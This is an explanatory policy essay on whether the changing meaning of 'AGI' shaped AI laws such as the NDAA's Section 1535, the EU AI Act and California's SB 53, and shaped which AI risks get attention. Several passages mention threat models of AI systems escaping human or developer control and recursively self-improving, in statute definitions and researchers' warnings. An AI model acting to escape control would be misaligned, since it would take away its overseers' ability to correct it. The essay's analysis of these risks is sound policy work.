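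Translation can change what a reader concludes about China's aims. In March 2026 a user of the forum LessWrong posted the five-year plan's clause under the title *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* and called it concerning. A commenter replied that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" might be a better translation, and the poster agreed that this "certainly changes things". The poster added that a five-year plan directs state resources in a way the 2017 plan did not, which is a reason to take the clause seriously under either translation.

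Translation's influence on anyone in government is harder to show. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for an American AGI programme without reporting in its key findings that China had one. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030". China's 2017 plan aimed to make the country the leader in AI as a whole by the same date, so OpenAI could have made this claim without a mistranslation of 通用人工智能. The claim is about AGI only if the speaker assumes that leading in AI means reaching AGI first.

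Another explanation, from Geopolitechs, is that American experts talk about AGI constantly while Chinese officials rarely discuss it in public, so outsiders speculate, sometimes about a secret "Manhattan Project". If that is right, a better translation would not help much. Translating the term as AGI probably made a race more believable to people who already expected one. But always translating it as general-purpose AI could mislead them in the other direction, by obscuring the fact that some institutes are trying to build AGI.

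## Did the change in meaning affect how AI laws are drafted?

The change in meaning has apparently had little effect on how AI laws are drafted. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all adopted laws on advanced AI, and none of them makes a company's duties depend on whether it has built AGI. EU governments were drafting rules for "general-purpose AI" a year before ChatGPT came out. One American statute does use the word AGI, but it binds only the Pentagon and doesn't define the term.

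### The definition that Congress dropped

On 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create a Pentagon committee on AGI. In December the U.S. Congress (2025) enacted a similar but rewritten text as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*. The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the annual defence act. The two texts list the same members for the committee and set the same deadlines, but they differ in these lines:

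| | S. 2604 (July 2025) | Section 1535 (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| First duty | Analyse how AI models could lead to AGI | Form a policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including any that approach or achieve AGI |
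| Strategy | For adopting AGI | For adopting and overseeing "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Safeguards | "Ethical and policy guardrails" | Technical ones too, with attention to human decisions and the ability to override AI |
| Rival countries | Their progress towards AGI | Their uses of AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |
| Definition of AGI | Yes | None |

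S. 2604 defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems designed for specific tasks. The definition is close to the British government's from 2023, but the word "potential" makes it easier to meet. "Potential" could refer to an ability that a system already has but nobody has drawn out, or to one that it might gain with more training. On the second reading, it is hard to think of a large language model that clearly wouldn't meet the definition.

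Section 1535 treats AGI as a future technology, since it lists systems that achieve AGI among those "more advanced than any existing" ones. A Pentagon official who believed Sam Altman's remark that month that OpenAI had built AGIs would have struggled to apply the sentence, because AGI would have had to be more advanced than any existing technology while already existing.

The word "existing" is also ambiguous in the same way as "today's" in the British definition of frontier AI. If it means December 2025, the committee's policy should cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra. If it means the day someone reads the law, the policy can never cover a system the Pentagon already has. The committee's other duties partly make up for this, because it must also study "advanced or general purpose" AI, even if the systems are no better than current ones.

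Neither S. 2604 nor section 1535 gives a reason for the missing definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, the leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated the final act between themselves, without a formal conference committee. Saying that the negotiators found AGI too vague or too controversial would be a guess.

Leaving AGI undefined does limited harm here, because the committee only has to meet, make plans and write a report, and it can choose its own definition. But Congress will have no standard for judging whether the report covers what it asked for.

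### Three readings of one section

Section 1535 didn't define AGI, so people explaining it supplied their own definitions, which differed. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* used IBM's definition of AGI as matching or exceeding human abilities "across any task", while S. 2604 had required only "most" cognitive tasks. A reader of the article would think Congress had asked the Pentagon to prepare for something considerably further off than the bill's sponsor had described.

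The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) does not mention AGI. It summarises the section in one sentence, describing the committee's job as shaping the Pentagon's "advanced AI strategy", analysing the technologies involved and identifying what resources they need. This is a fair summary, since AGI is only part of the section's subject.

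The third reading confuses general-purpose AI with AGI. In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) describe the committee's duties, but write "advanced AI or AGI" where the section refers to "advanced or general purpose" AI. The section uses both terms, so Congress may well have meant different things by them. In European law, a general-purpose model is the kind that already runs chatbots.

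The meaning of "general purpose" affects which AI systems the law covers. The committee's strategy for "advanced or general purpose" AI must assess whether people can override it and how commanders will keep oversight of their missions. If "general purpose" means versatile, this covers modest language models that the Pentagon already uses for paperwork. If it means AGI, those models are covered only if they count as "advanced", which the section doesn't define either. The most capable models are covered under both readings.

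### What the committee has done

The Pentagon had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026. In early March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to stress the committee's importance and request a staff briefing within 60 days. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published the letter in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*. Banks suggested six areas of work, most of them about China, and referred to "so-called artificial general intelligence or artificial superintelligence". He did not ask how the committee would define either term. His more specific questions didn't need a definition. For example, he asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to speed up its own development, and how the United States would notice if China were close to achieving this.

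Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, had a seat on the committee by law. In May he gave a House subcommittee a long account of the department's AI work, reporting that its platform for frontier AI had over 1.2 million users and had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) mentions neither the committee nor AGI. The omission of the committee is weak evidence that it was inactive, since he was describing what his own office did.

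By 30 June, Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that the Pentagon had set up the committee or that it had met. They point out that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either step. The law also gives the committee no staff or budget, so its members, who include some of the most senior people in the military, may well delegate the work. The report is due on 31 January 2027, and the committee will shut down at the end of that year.

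### A higher bar in the next defence bill

AGI came up again while Congress was working on the 2027 defence act. In March 2026, With Honor (2026), an organisation that supports veterans in politics, proposed making the Pentagon's AI chief responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June, Representative Pat Harrigan offered a much more detailed plan, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Among other things, it would have the Pentagon consider running its own secure project to develop AGI, which recalls the "Manhattan Project" that a congressional commission proposed in 2024.

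Harrigan's amendment defines AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains", including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear applications, cyberattacks, persuasion, research and self-improvement. S. 2604 compared AI with human intelligence in general, whereas the amendment compares it with human experts and names the fields that worry defence planners. A system that could do nearly every office job as well as an average employee would be AGI under S. 2604 but not under Harrigan's definition. The threshold rose in less than a year, but two different politicians wrote the definitions for different purposes, so the change is not strictly drift.

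The amendment also directs the Pentagon to write internal definitions for several "tiers" of AGI, to guide what intelligence agencies look for and what the Pentagon buys. Officials could revise the tiers as the technology changed, without waiting for Congress, but the Pentagon would be setting the standard that triggers its own plans and spending. Harrigan's definition would not fill the gap in section 1535 either, because it applies only to the part of the law that the amendment changes.

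### What binding laws use instead

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It defines such a model as one that "displays significant generality" and is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition does not mention human intelligence, so a model could qualify even if it were worse than people at every task, as long as it was competent at enough of them.

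The Act adds stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing them for dangerous behaviour and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Since that is hard to establish in advance, the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 elementary calculations, such as additions or multiplications.

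This compute threshold is a presumption, so a company can argue that its model is less capable than expected from its compute. The European Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the group, based on factors such as its test results and how many businesses use it.

The American state laws also rely on computing power, but more rigidly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are models trained on broad data using more than 10^26 operations. Developers can't argue that a model above this threshold should be exempt, and officials can't add a model below it. The heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10^26 operations. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison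 Foerster describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

SB 53 uses compute to determine which developers must write a safety framework, and it describes dangerous abilities only to specify what the framework must cover. The framework has to address "catastrophic risk", which includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

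### One chatbot under three laws

Take ChatGPT running on GPT-6 Astra. The laws ask different things about it.

| Test | Does Astra meet it? | What settles the matter | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604's definition of AGI | Probably | Its potential to match people at most cognitive tasks | The Pentagon, for its own planning |
| California's compute threshold | Yes, if training took over 10^26 operations | OpenAI's training records | OpenAI first, then the state attorney general and the courts |
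| EU definition of a general-purpose model | Yes | The range of tasks it does competently | OpenAI first, then the European Commission |
| EU systemic risk | Presumed, if training took over 10^25 operations | Training records, or the Commission's assessment | The Commission, subject to the EU courts |

If training Astra took 6 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that it posed systemic risk, but California's law on frontier models would not apply. The difference comes entirely from where the two legislatures set their thresholds, not from the model's abilities. Under S. 2604, the number of operations would be irrelevant, and the Pentagon could keep disputing the meaning of "potential".

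If OpenAI found a better training method and made an equally capable model with 8 × 10^24 operations, the model would fall below both compute thresholds. It would still be a general-purpose model in the EU, and the Commission could still decide that it poses systemic risk, but California would have to change its law to cover it. Conversely, an inefficient developer might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model that exceeds both thresholds but doesn't meet S. 2604's definition.

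The EU also distinguishes the chatbot from the model. ChatGPT is a general-purpose AI *system*, and Astra is the general-purpose *model* inside it. The duties described above apply to the company that provides the model, and not normally to another firm that builds a customer-service chatbot on Astra. None of the congressional definitions of AGI makes this distinction. The one in S. 2604 refers to "systems", so it's unclear whether to judge Astra alone or Astra with the tools and memory that OpenAI supplies. The choice can matter a lot, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

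### Triggers that are easy to measure and quick to age

Before training begins, a developer can work out whether a model will exceed a compute threshold. This is a great practical advantage over capability tests, which can't be run until the model exists. For a language model, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at once, multiplied by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data.

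The same formula shows how such a threshold ages. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model had 37 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}$$

That is about a third of the EU's threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. The EU's presumption therefore did not cover a model close to the frontier less than six months after the AI Act came into force, and before the rules for such models applied.

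The threshold also became less selective. When EU negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 that did. The threshold was meant to pick out the most powerful models, but it was on course to include ordinary ones, while efficient new models fell below it.

Lawmakers knew that this might happen. The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold without new legislation. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update its definitions, though the legislature would still have to enact any changes.

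Other countable triggers can also miss important systems. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its "major" AI systems by January 2028, and a system is major if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues object that some of the most powerful systems, used for the most consequential work, might have only a few users. The section also exempts systems still in research or testing, where a new ability is likely to appear first.

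A definition of AGI based on human ability would stay current longer than these triggers. People's abilities change very slowly, so "most cognitive tasks" would mean much the same in 2035 as in 2025. But someone has to choose the tasks and the people to compare against, and a company with money at stake would contest both choices. OpenAI and Microsoft put AGI in a contract but later dropped it. A law could specify the tests, but developers would train for them, and the tests would then become outdated too.

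One possible compromise is a capability threshold for a particular danger, such as serious help with a pathogen. Harrigan's list of domains moves in this direction but groups them all under the term AGI. It isn't clear whether a model that was superb at cyberattacks but useless at persuasion would count as AGI, although it would plainly concern the Pentagon.

### Superintelligence by bill and by order

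The term "superintelligence" also appears in proposed American legislation. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems before release. The bill describes artificial superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals by itself for long periods, can match or exceed people at most tasks, and could modify itself in ways that escape human control.

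The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's description of superintelligence sets almost the same performance level as S. 2604 set for AGI two months earlier. That level is lower than the one Harrigan later gave for AGI, which requires expert performance. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligent mainly because of its autonomy and the danger it poses, and it need not be far better than the best humans. Even so, the duty to submit a system for testing depends on a compute threshold, again 10^26 operations, while superintelligence is something the programme monitors for.

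A year later, the word took on a far wider official meaning. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". According to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), the new terms cover the same technologies under the order as the existing legal definition of AI. In official correspondence, "super intelligence" therefore includes a program that sorts veterans' letters by subject, if the program meets that definition.

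The order quickly changed office names and job titles, but it did not change the law. Stanley's office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, and several departments, including the Treasury and the State Department, gave their chief AI officers new titles. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that existing rules on AI stay the same unless Congress amends them, and that in research and industry "super intelligence" usually refers to hypothetical future systems.

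In early December Trump defended the new name as "a much more accurate term", but some agencies were still using "AI", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

The confusion could reach legislation. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted the order's meaning and also passed something like the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, federal law would use nearly the same word for a spam filter and for a machine that might escape human control. Each statute could define its own term, as statutes often do, but anyone who read one using the other's definition would badly misjudge what it covers.

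### Did the drift cause any of this?

The EU offers the best test because its drafts are dated. The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, with strict rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. It did not address general-purpose systems, which have no single intended purpose. In November 2021, a compromise text from Slovenia, which then chaired the negotiations between member states, introduced the term "general purpose AI systems". The term was first used to say that such systems would not fall under the AI Act merely because they could be put to a regulated use.

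France proposed obligations for general-purpose AI systems under the EU's AI Act in May 2022. In November, shortly before ChatGPT's release, national ambassadors agreed on a text that included such obligations, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The term "general-purpose AI", which solved a problem in the Act's design, was already in the drafts before ChatGPT, so a change in the meaning of AGI that began afterwards can't have led the EU to choose it.

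ChatGPT influenced the later drafting. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for "foundation models", the large models on which developers build many products. In December the negotiators agreed on the distinction between models and systems, and on the compute threshold. But lawmakers had reason to act because millions of people were using a powerful new product, and they would have had that reason even if nobody had called it AGI.

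The timing is less helpful in the United States, where the main compute thresholds came after ChatGPT. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and states later used the same figure. By 2023 people were already arguing about whether GPT-4 was AGI, so drafters may have avoided the word for that reason. But a simpler explanation is that a law threatening companies with fines needs a test they can apply to themselves, and no definition of AGI has provided one.

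The 2026 defence act fits this explanation. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to assess particular systems and uses a count of users. Section 1535 calls for advice about the future and mentions AGI without defining it. Congress removed the definition but kept the term, and somebody worried that the term had become ambiguous would presumably have dropped it or kept it defined.

Drafting notes or interviews might still show that legislators rejected the term AGI because its meaning had shifted. Without such evidence, the term's long-standing vagueness is a more plausible reason than any recent change, since a lawmaker in 2015 would have had the same trouble using it as a legal trigger.

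Changes in what people mean by AGI can have more effect on laws that leave the term undefined. When a statute defines a word, officials and courts apply that definition, so changes in ordinary usage make little difference. Section 1535 doesn't define AGI. If the committee's members think of it as a good chatbot, their report could be about software the department already has, and if they think of it as superintelligence, they could spend their few meetings on machines that nobody has built.

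## Did the change in meaning affect which risks get attention?

The change in meaning seems to have had little effect on which risks get attention, but the performance of new models had a large effect. When GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, some officials and journalists took warnings about AGI less seriously. The warnings returned in 2026 as models became much stronger, though usually without the term AGI. There is very little evidence that the word AGI changed budgets or rules.

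People who think the word does matter have argued that calling chatbots AGI makes warnings about AGI look wrong, that talk of AGI distracts from present harms, that treating AGI as a prize leads people to put speed ahead of safety, and that those who warn of catastrophe have had to use other terms.

### Did GPT-5 refute the warnings?

The change in meaning could lead people to dismiss earlier warnings about AGI. Suppose someone hears in 2023 that AGI could wipe out humanity, and in 2025 that the chatbot on her phone is AGI. The chatbot gets recipes wrong and has hurt nobody she knows, so she decides the warning was false. But the warning was about a system that could outwit humans, while the chatbot is AGI only in the sense that it can attempt many kinds of task.

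GPT-5 is the usual example of this effect, but it fits loosely because OpenAI called the model "a significant step along the path to AGI", not AGI itself, as Startup Daily (2025) reported. Most of the reaction was about the pace of progress. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects headlines from the time, including one in the Financial Times about whether AI was "hitting a wall". Goldman reported that Ben Goertzel publicly called GPT-5 impressive but nowhere near true AGI, since it lacked real understanding and could not learn continuously. These commentators concluded that AGI was further away than companies had suggested, not that it had arrived and turned out to be harmless.

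David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, gave the best-known official reaction in a post two days after the release (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025). He wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong" because they had predicted a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths (full post in Marginal Revolution, *David Sacks is correct*, 2025).

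Sacks used "AGI" for a stage in a runaway process, which is close to the sense that had shifted towards superintelligence. He did not name GPT-5 or call any model AGI, so his argument didn't depend on applying the term to chatbots.

Sacks's argument was a good one against the view that one company had already pulled away from the rest. It was weaker against the prediction that this would happen once AI could carry out most AI research, because the models of 2025 could not do that. Sacks also wrote that the situation could change, and that models still needed people to set their goals and check their work.

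He also dismissed a more immediate risk by comparing it to AGI, writing that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". But jobs can disappear without a take-off, even if AGI is not near. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, cited a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs that July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates", though that category is too broad to show how many jobs AI had replaced.

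Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further. *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* quotes him calling the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was "now effectively proven wrong". It also quotes a reply from the commentator Prinz, who thought this conclusion depended on how OpenAI had named its products. OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3, which it had released four months earlier, or to an unreleased model that had performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

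Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* likewise blamed the name. The label "GPT-5", rather than "AGI", misled people in August 2025, because they expected each new GPT number to mean a much bigger model and GPT-5 was a refinement. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, and GPT-5's performance fitted the existing trend on its graph.

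An article in Transformer expressed concern that people like Sacks would have a false sense of security, and *GPT-5 the reverse DeepSeek moment* claimed that Washington was rapidly deciding AGI was no longer a worry. Neither article identifies a programme that lost funding or a rule that officials dropped as a result. The White House had left AGI out of its AI Action Plan in July, before GPT-5 came out.

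September 2026 is a better test, because this time prominent people did call a product AGI. Greg Brockman announced "the AGI era" on 3 September, and Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. If such claims discredit warnings, the warnings should have lost force. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a post that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it two days later. In CBS News's *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, published that month, Sacks said, "I think this is becoming a panic."

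This is only one episode, and the warnings might have spread even further if nobody had called the model AGI. But if the label discredited the warnings, it didn't do so enough to stop them from dominating the news.

### Does AGI distract from present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The worry is that attention is limited, so a parliamentary committee that spends its only hearing on machines that might escape human control can't use it to examine hiring software that discriminates. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also argues that the idea of an unstoppable race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people.

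Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. All three took place between February and June 2024, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

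Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened.

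The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because testing many hypotheses makes some false positives likely.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
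| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. Only one of the seven did, in Study 2, where people thought immediate harms would matter less. That result just missed the usual cut-off of 0.05, so it deserves some weight, but it was not reproduced in Study 3, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales looks unlikely, based on a calculation from Study 3's effects and unadjusted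 p-values.

People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi tested messages about existential risk, not the word AGI. An advertisement, for example, could use the word without mentioning extinction, and the effect might be different.

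The ratings also let people express more worry about every risk at once, but a ministry with a fixed budget can't spend more on every risk. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

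Some evidence about experts comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for which 272 of them reviewed 24 risks and chose the three that worried them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the experts, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random choices would have given every risk 12.5%, so the experts had preferences, but no single risk dominated.

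The distraction claim is true only if talk of catastrophe changed something, such as investment in AI, and that change then reduced work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers these steps separately and gives a simpler explanation for the first, which is that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the resulting speed of development made more people worry about catastrophe. It accepts, however, that talk about future systems could distract people if it is very abstract and openly plays down current harms.

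Real incidents can also draw attention to present harms while people are arguing about AGI. In the week after GPT-5's release, Transformer reported on an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Senator Josh Hawley announced a congressional investigation in response. A month later, he and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill on testing advanced AI, which covered superintelligence. Hawley is only one senator, but he pursued both kinds of risk.

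The effect on budgets is unknown, because no one seems to have compared what agencies spent on work such as enforcing discrimination law and studying catastrophic risks before and after they took up the idea of AGI. The one American statute that names AGI gave its committee no staff or money, so it can't have diverted much from other work.

### A race with a finish line

The term AGI could also affect priorities by making AI development look like a race with a winner. If only the winner benefits, any delay for safety testing might leave a country with nothing. In a critique of forecasts by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, Lawfare argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, "national security powers can justify nearly anything" to build it first. Its examples included nationalising laboratories and restricting the participation of foreign researchers. A short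 timeline would also leave too little time to develop new safety methods.

Even in such a race, a company can sometimes do better by slowing down. Suppose a month of extra testing would cut its chance of finishing first from 60% to 55%, and the chance that its system causes a disaster from 20% to 5%. Its chance of winning safely would be 48% without the testing (0.60 × 0.80) and about 52% with it (0.55 × 0.95). Skipping the testing makes sense if the danger is much smaller than in this example, or if a rival's victory would itself be a disaster. Calling AGI a prize makes it easy to leave the danger out of the calculation, because people generally assume that a prize is safe to own.

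The best evidence that anyone in government thought this way is a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The AI Now Institute goes further, accusing both the Biden and Trump administrations of using investment, executive power and a lack of regulation to push American companies ahead in a "race to AGI".

It is hard to blame the term AGI for the race with China, because the White House pursued that race without using it. Krishnan, the adviser who thought imminent AGI had been a distraction, told Axios in September 2025 that the race was over chips, models and applications, and that the aim was for most of the world to use American ones (*How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025). A government that believes in this kind of race still has reason to hurry, though it might lose only some customers from a month's delay.

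Putting national security first doesn't always speed up AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes how, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models. The department cited national security concerns but did not explain them. The order restricted a leading company, and because it applied to two particular models, officials did not have to decide whether either was AGI.

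Fear of losing to China also shapes the views of people who want AI development to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects a complete pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research immediately and seek a deal with China. But if China refused and seemed determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. They disagree about how fast it is safe to go, and neither argument would change much if "AGI" replaced "AI".

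### New words for the same fear?

The best-known warning about AI did not use the term AGI. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei among the signatories, and their companies were all trying to build AGI or something like it. If people who warn of catastrophe later stopped using the term, they did not have to change the wording of their best-known statement to do so.

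The next big statement did use a more specific term, "superintelligence". It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the statement to 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which organised it, later reported almost 65,000 signatures.

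*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". This is stricter than most definitions of AGI but easier to meet than the congressional commission's, which required AGI to beat the sharpest minds at *every* task. Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, supported the statement with a comment about AGI, so not everyone involved had switched from "AGI" to "superintelligence".

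The word "superintelligence" had the advantage of making clear that the proposed ban did not cover existing products. By October 2025, some people already thought that chatbots were AGI, and a ban on AGI might have sounded to them like a ban on ChatGPT. The change in meaning could plausibly have influenced the wording in this way, but the institute did not give this as a reason.

In 2026 many of the warnings were about *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic published a report on it on 4 June. The next day Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reported that the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if this began. By September, Siegler (2026), in *AI's "No Fate" Future*, thought RSI had replaced AGI as the troubling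 acronym. The Future of Life Institute then put the term in the title of its November campaign (*Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

AGI is a level of ability, whereas RSI is a process that might begin in a system that is excellent at AI research but poor at many other things. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) had argued that AI could threaten humanity's existence without being AGI, human-level or superintelligent, so researchers had a good reason to describe the danger in other terms before ChatGPT existed. But the idea of self-improvement is old too, and was part of the "rapid take-off" that Sacks dismissed in 2025.

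Interest in RSI rose suddenly, most likely because AI had begun to do much more of the work of AI research. The Future of Life Institute cites Anthropic's IPO filing, which disclosed that its model Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and a METR report with evidence that AI had nearly doubled the speed of development at Anthropic. The institute was attacking the company and chose its evidence accordingly, but both figures came from other sources. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also gave drastically faster progress since the summer as his first reason for wanting to slow down.

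Campaigners also had a tactical reason to change their wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise the public for long. People became more concerned when the messages were about nearer harms, such as damage to jobs, relationships or mental health. Still, several of the most prominent warnings of late 2026 were about extinction, and were more blunt than earlier ones. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

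Both wrote of "AI", as the 2023 statement had. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, instead warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". People who warn of catastrophe have therefore not settled on a replacement for AGI. Some care little which term is used. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman in 2025 that companies were trying to build systems smarter than any human, and that "whatever you call this, it's dangerous".

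The concern had also spread among AI researchers by November 2026. That month, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey doesn't show that a change of vocabulary persuaded them, and researchers who use these models every day had more direct evidence to rely on.

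### What triggers a company's safety rules?

The word AGI would matter more if companies had to take precautions when they reached it. OpenAI's Charter does make a promise of this kind, to help rivals instead of racing them. But the detailed safety frameworks that companies use to decide how to handle a model mostly rely on capability thresholds. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set thresholds for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model can cross one of these thresholds without meeting any definition of AGI.

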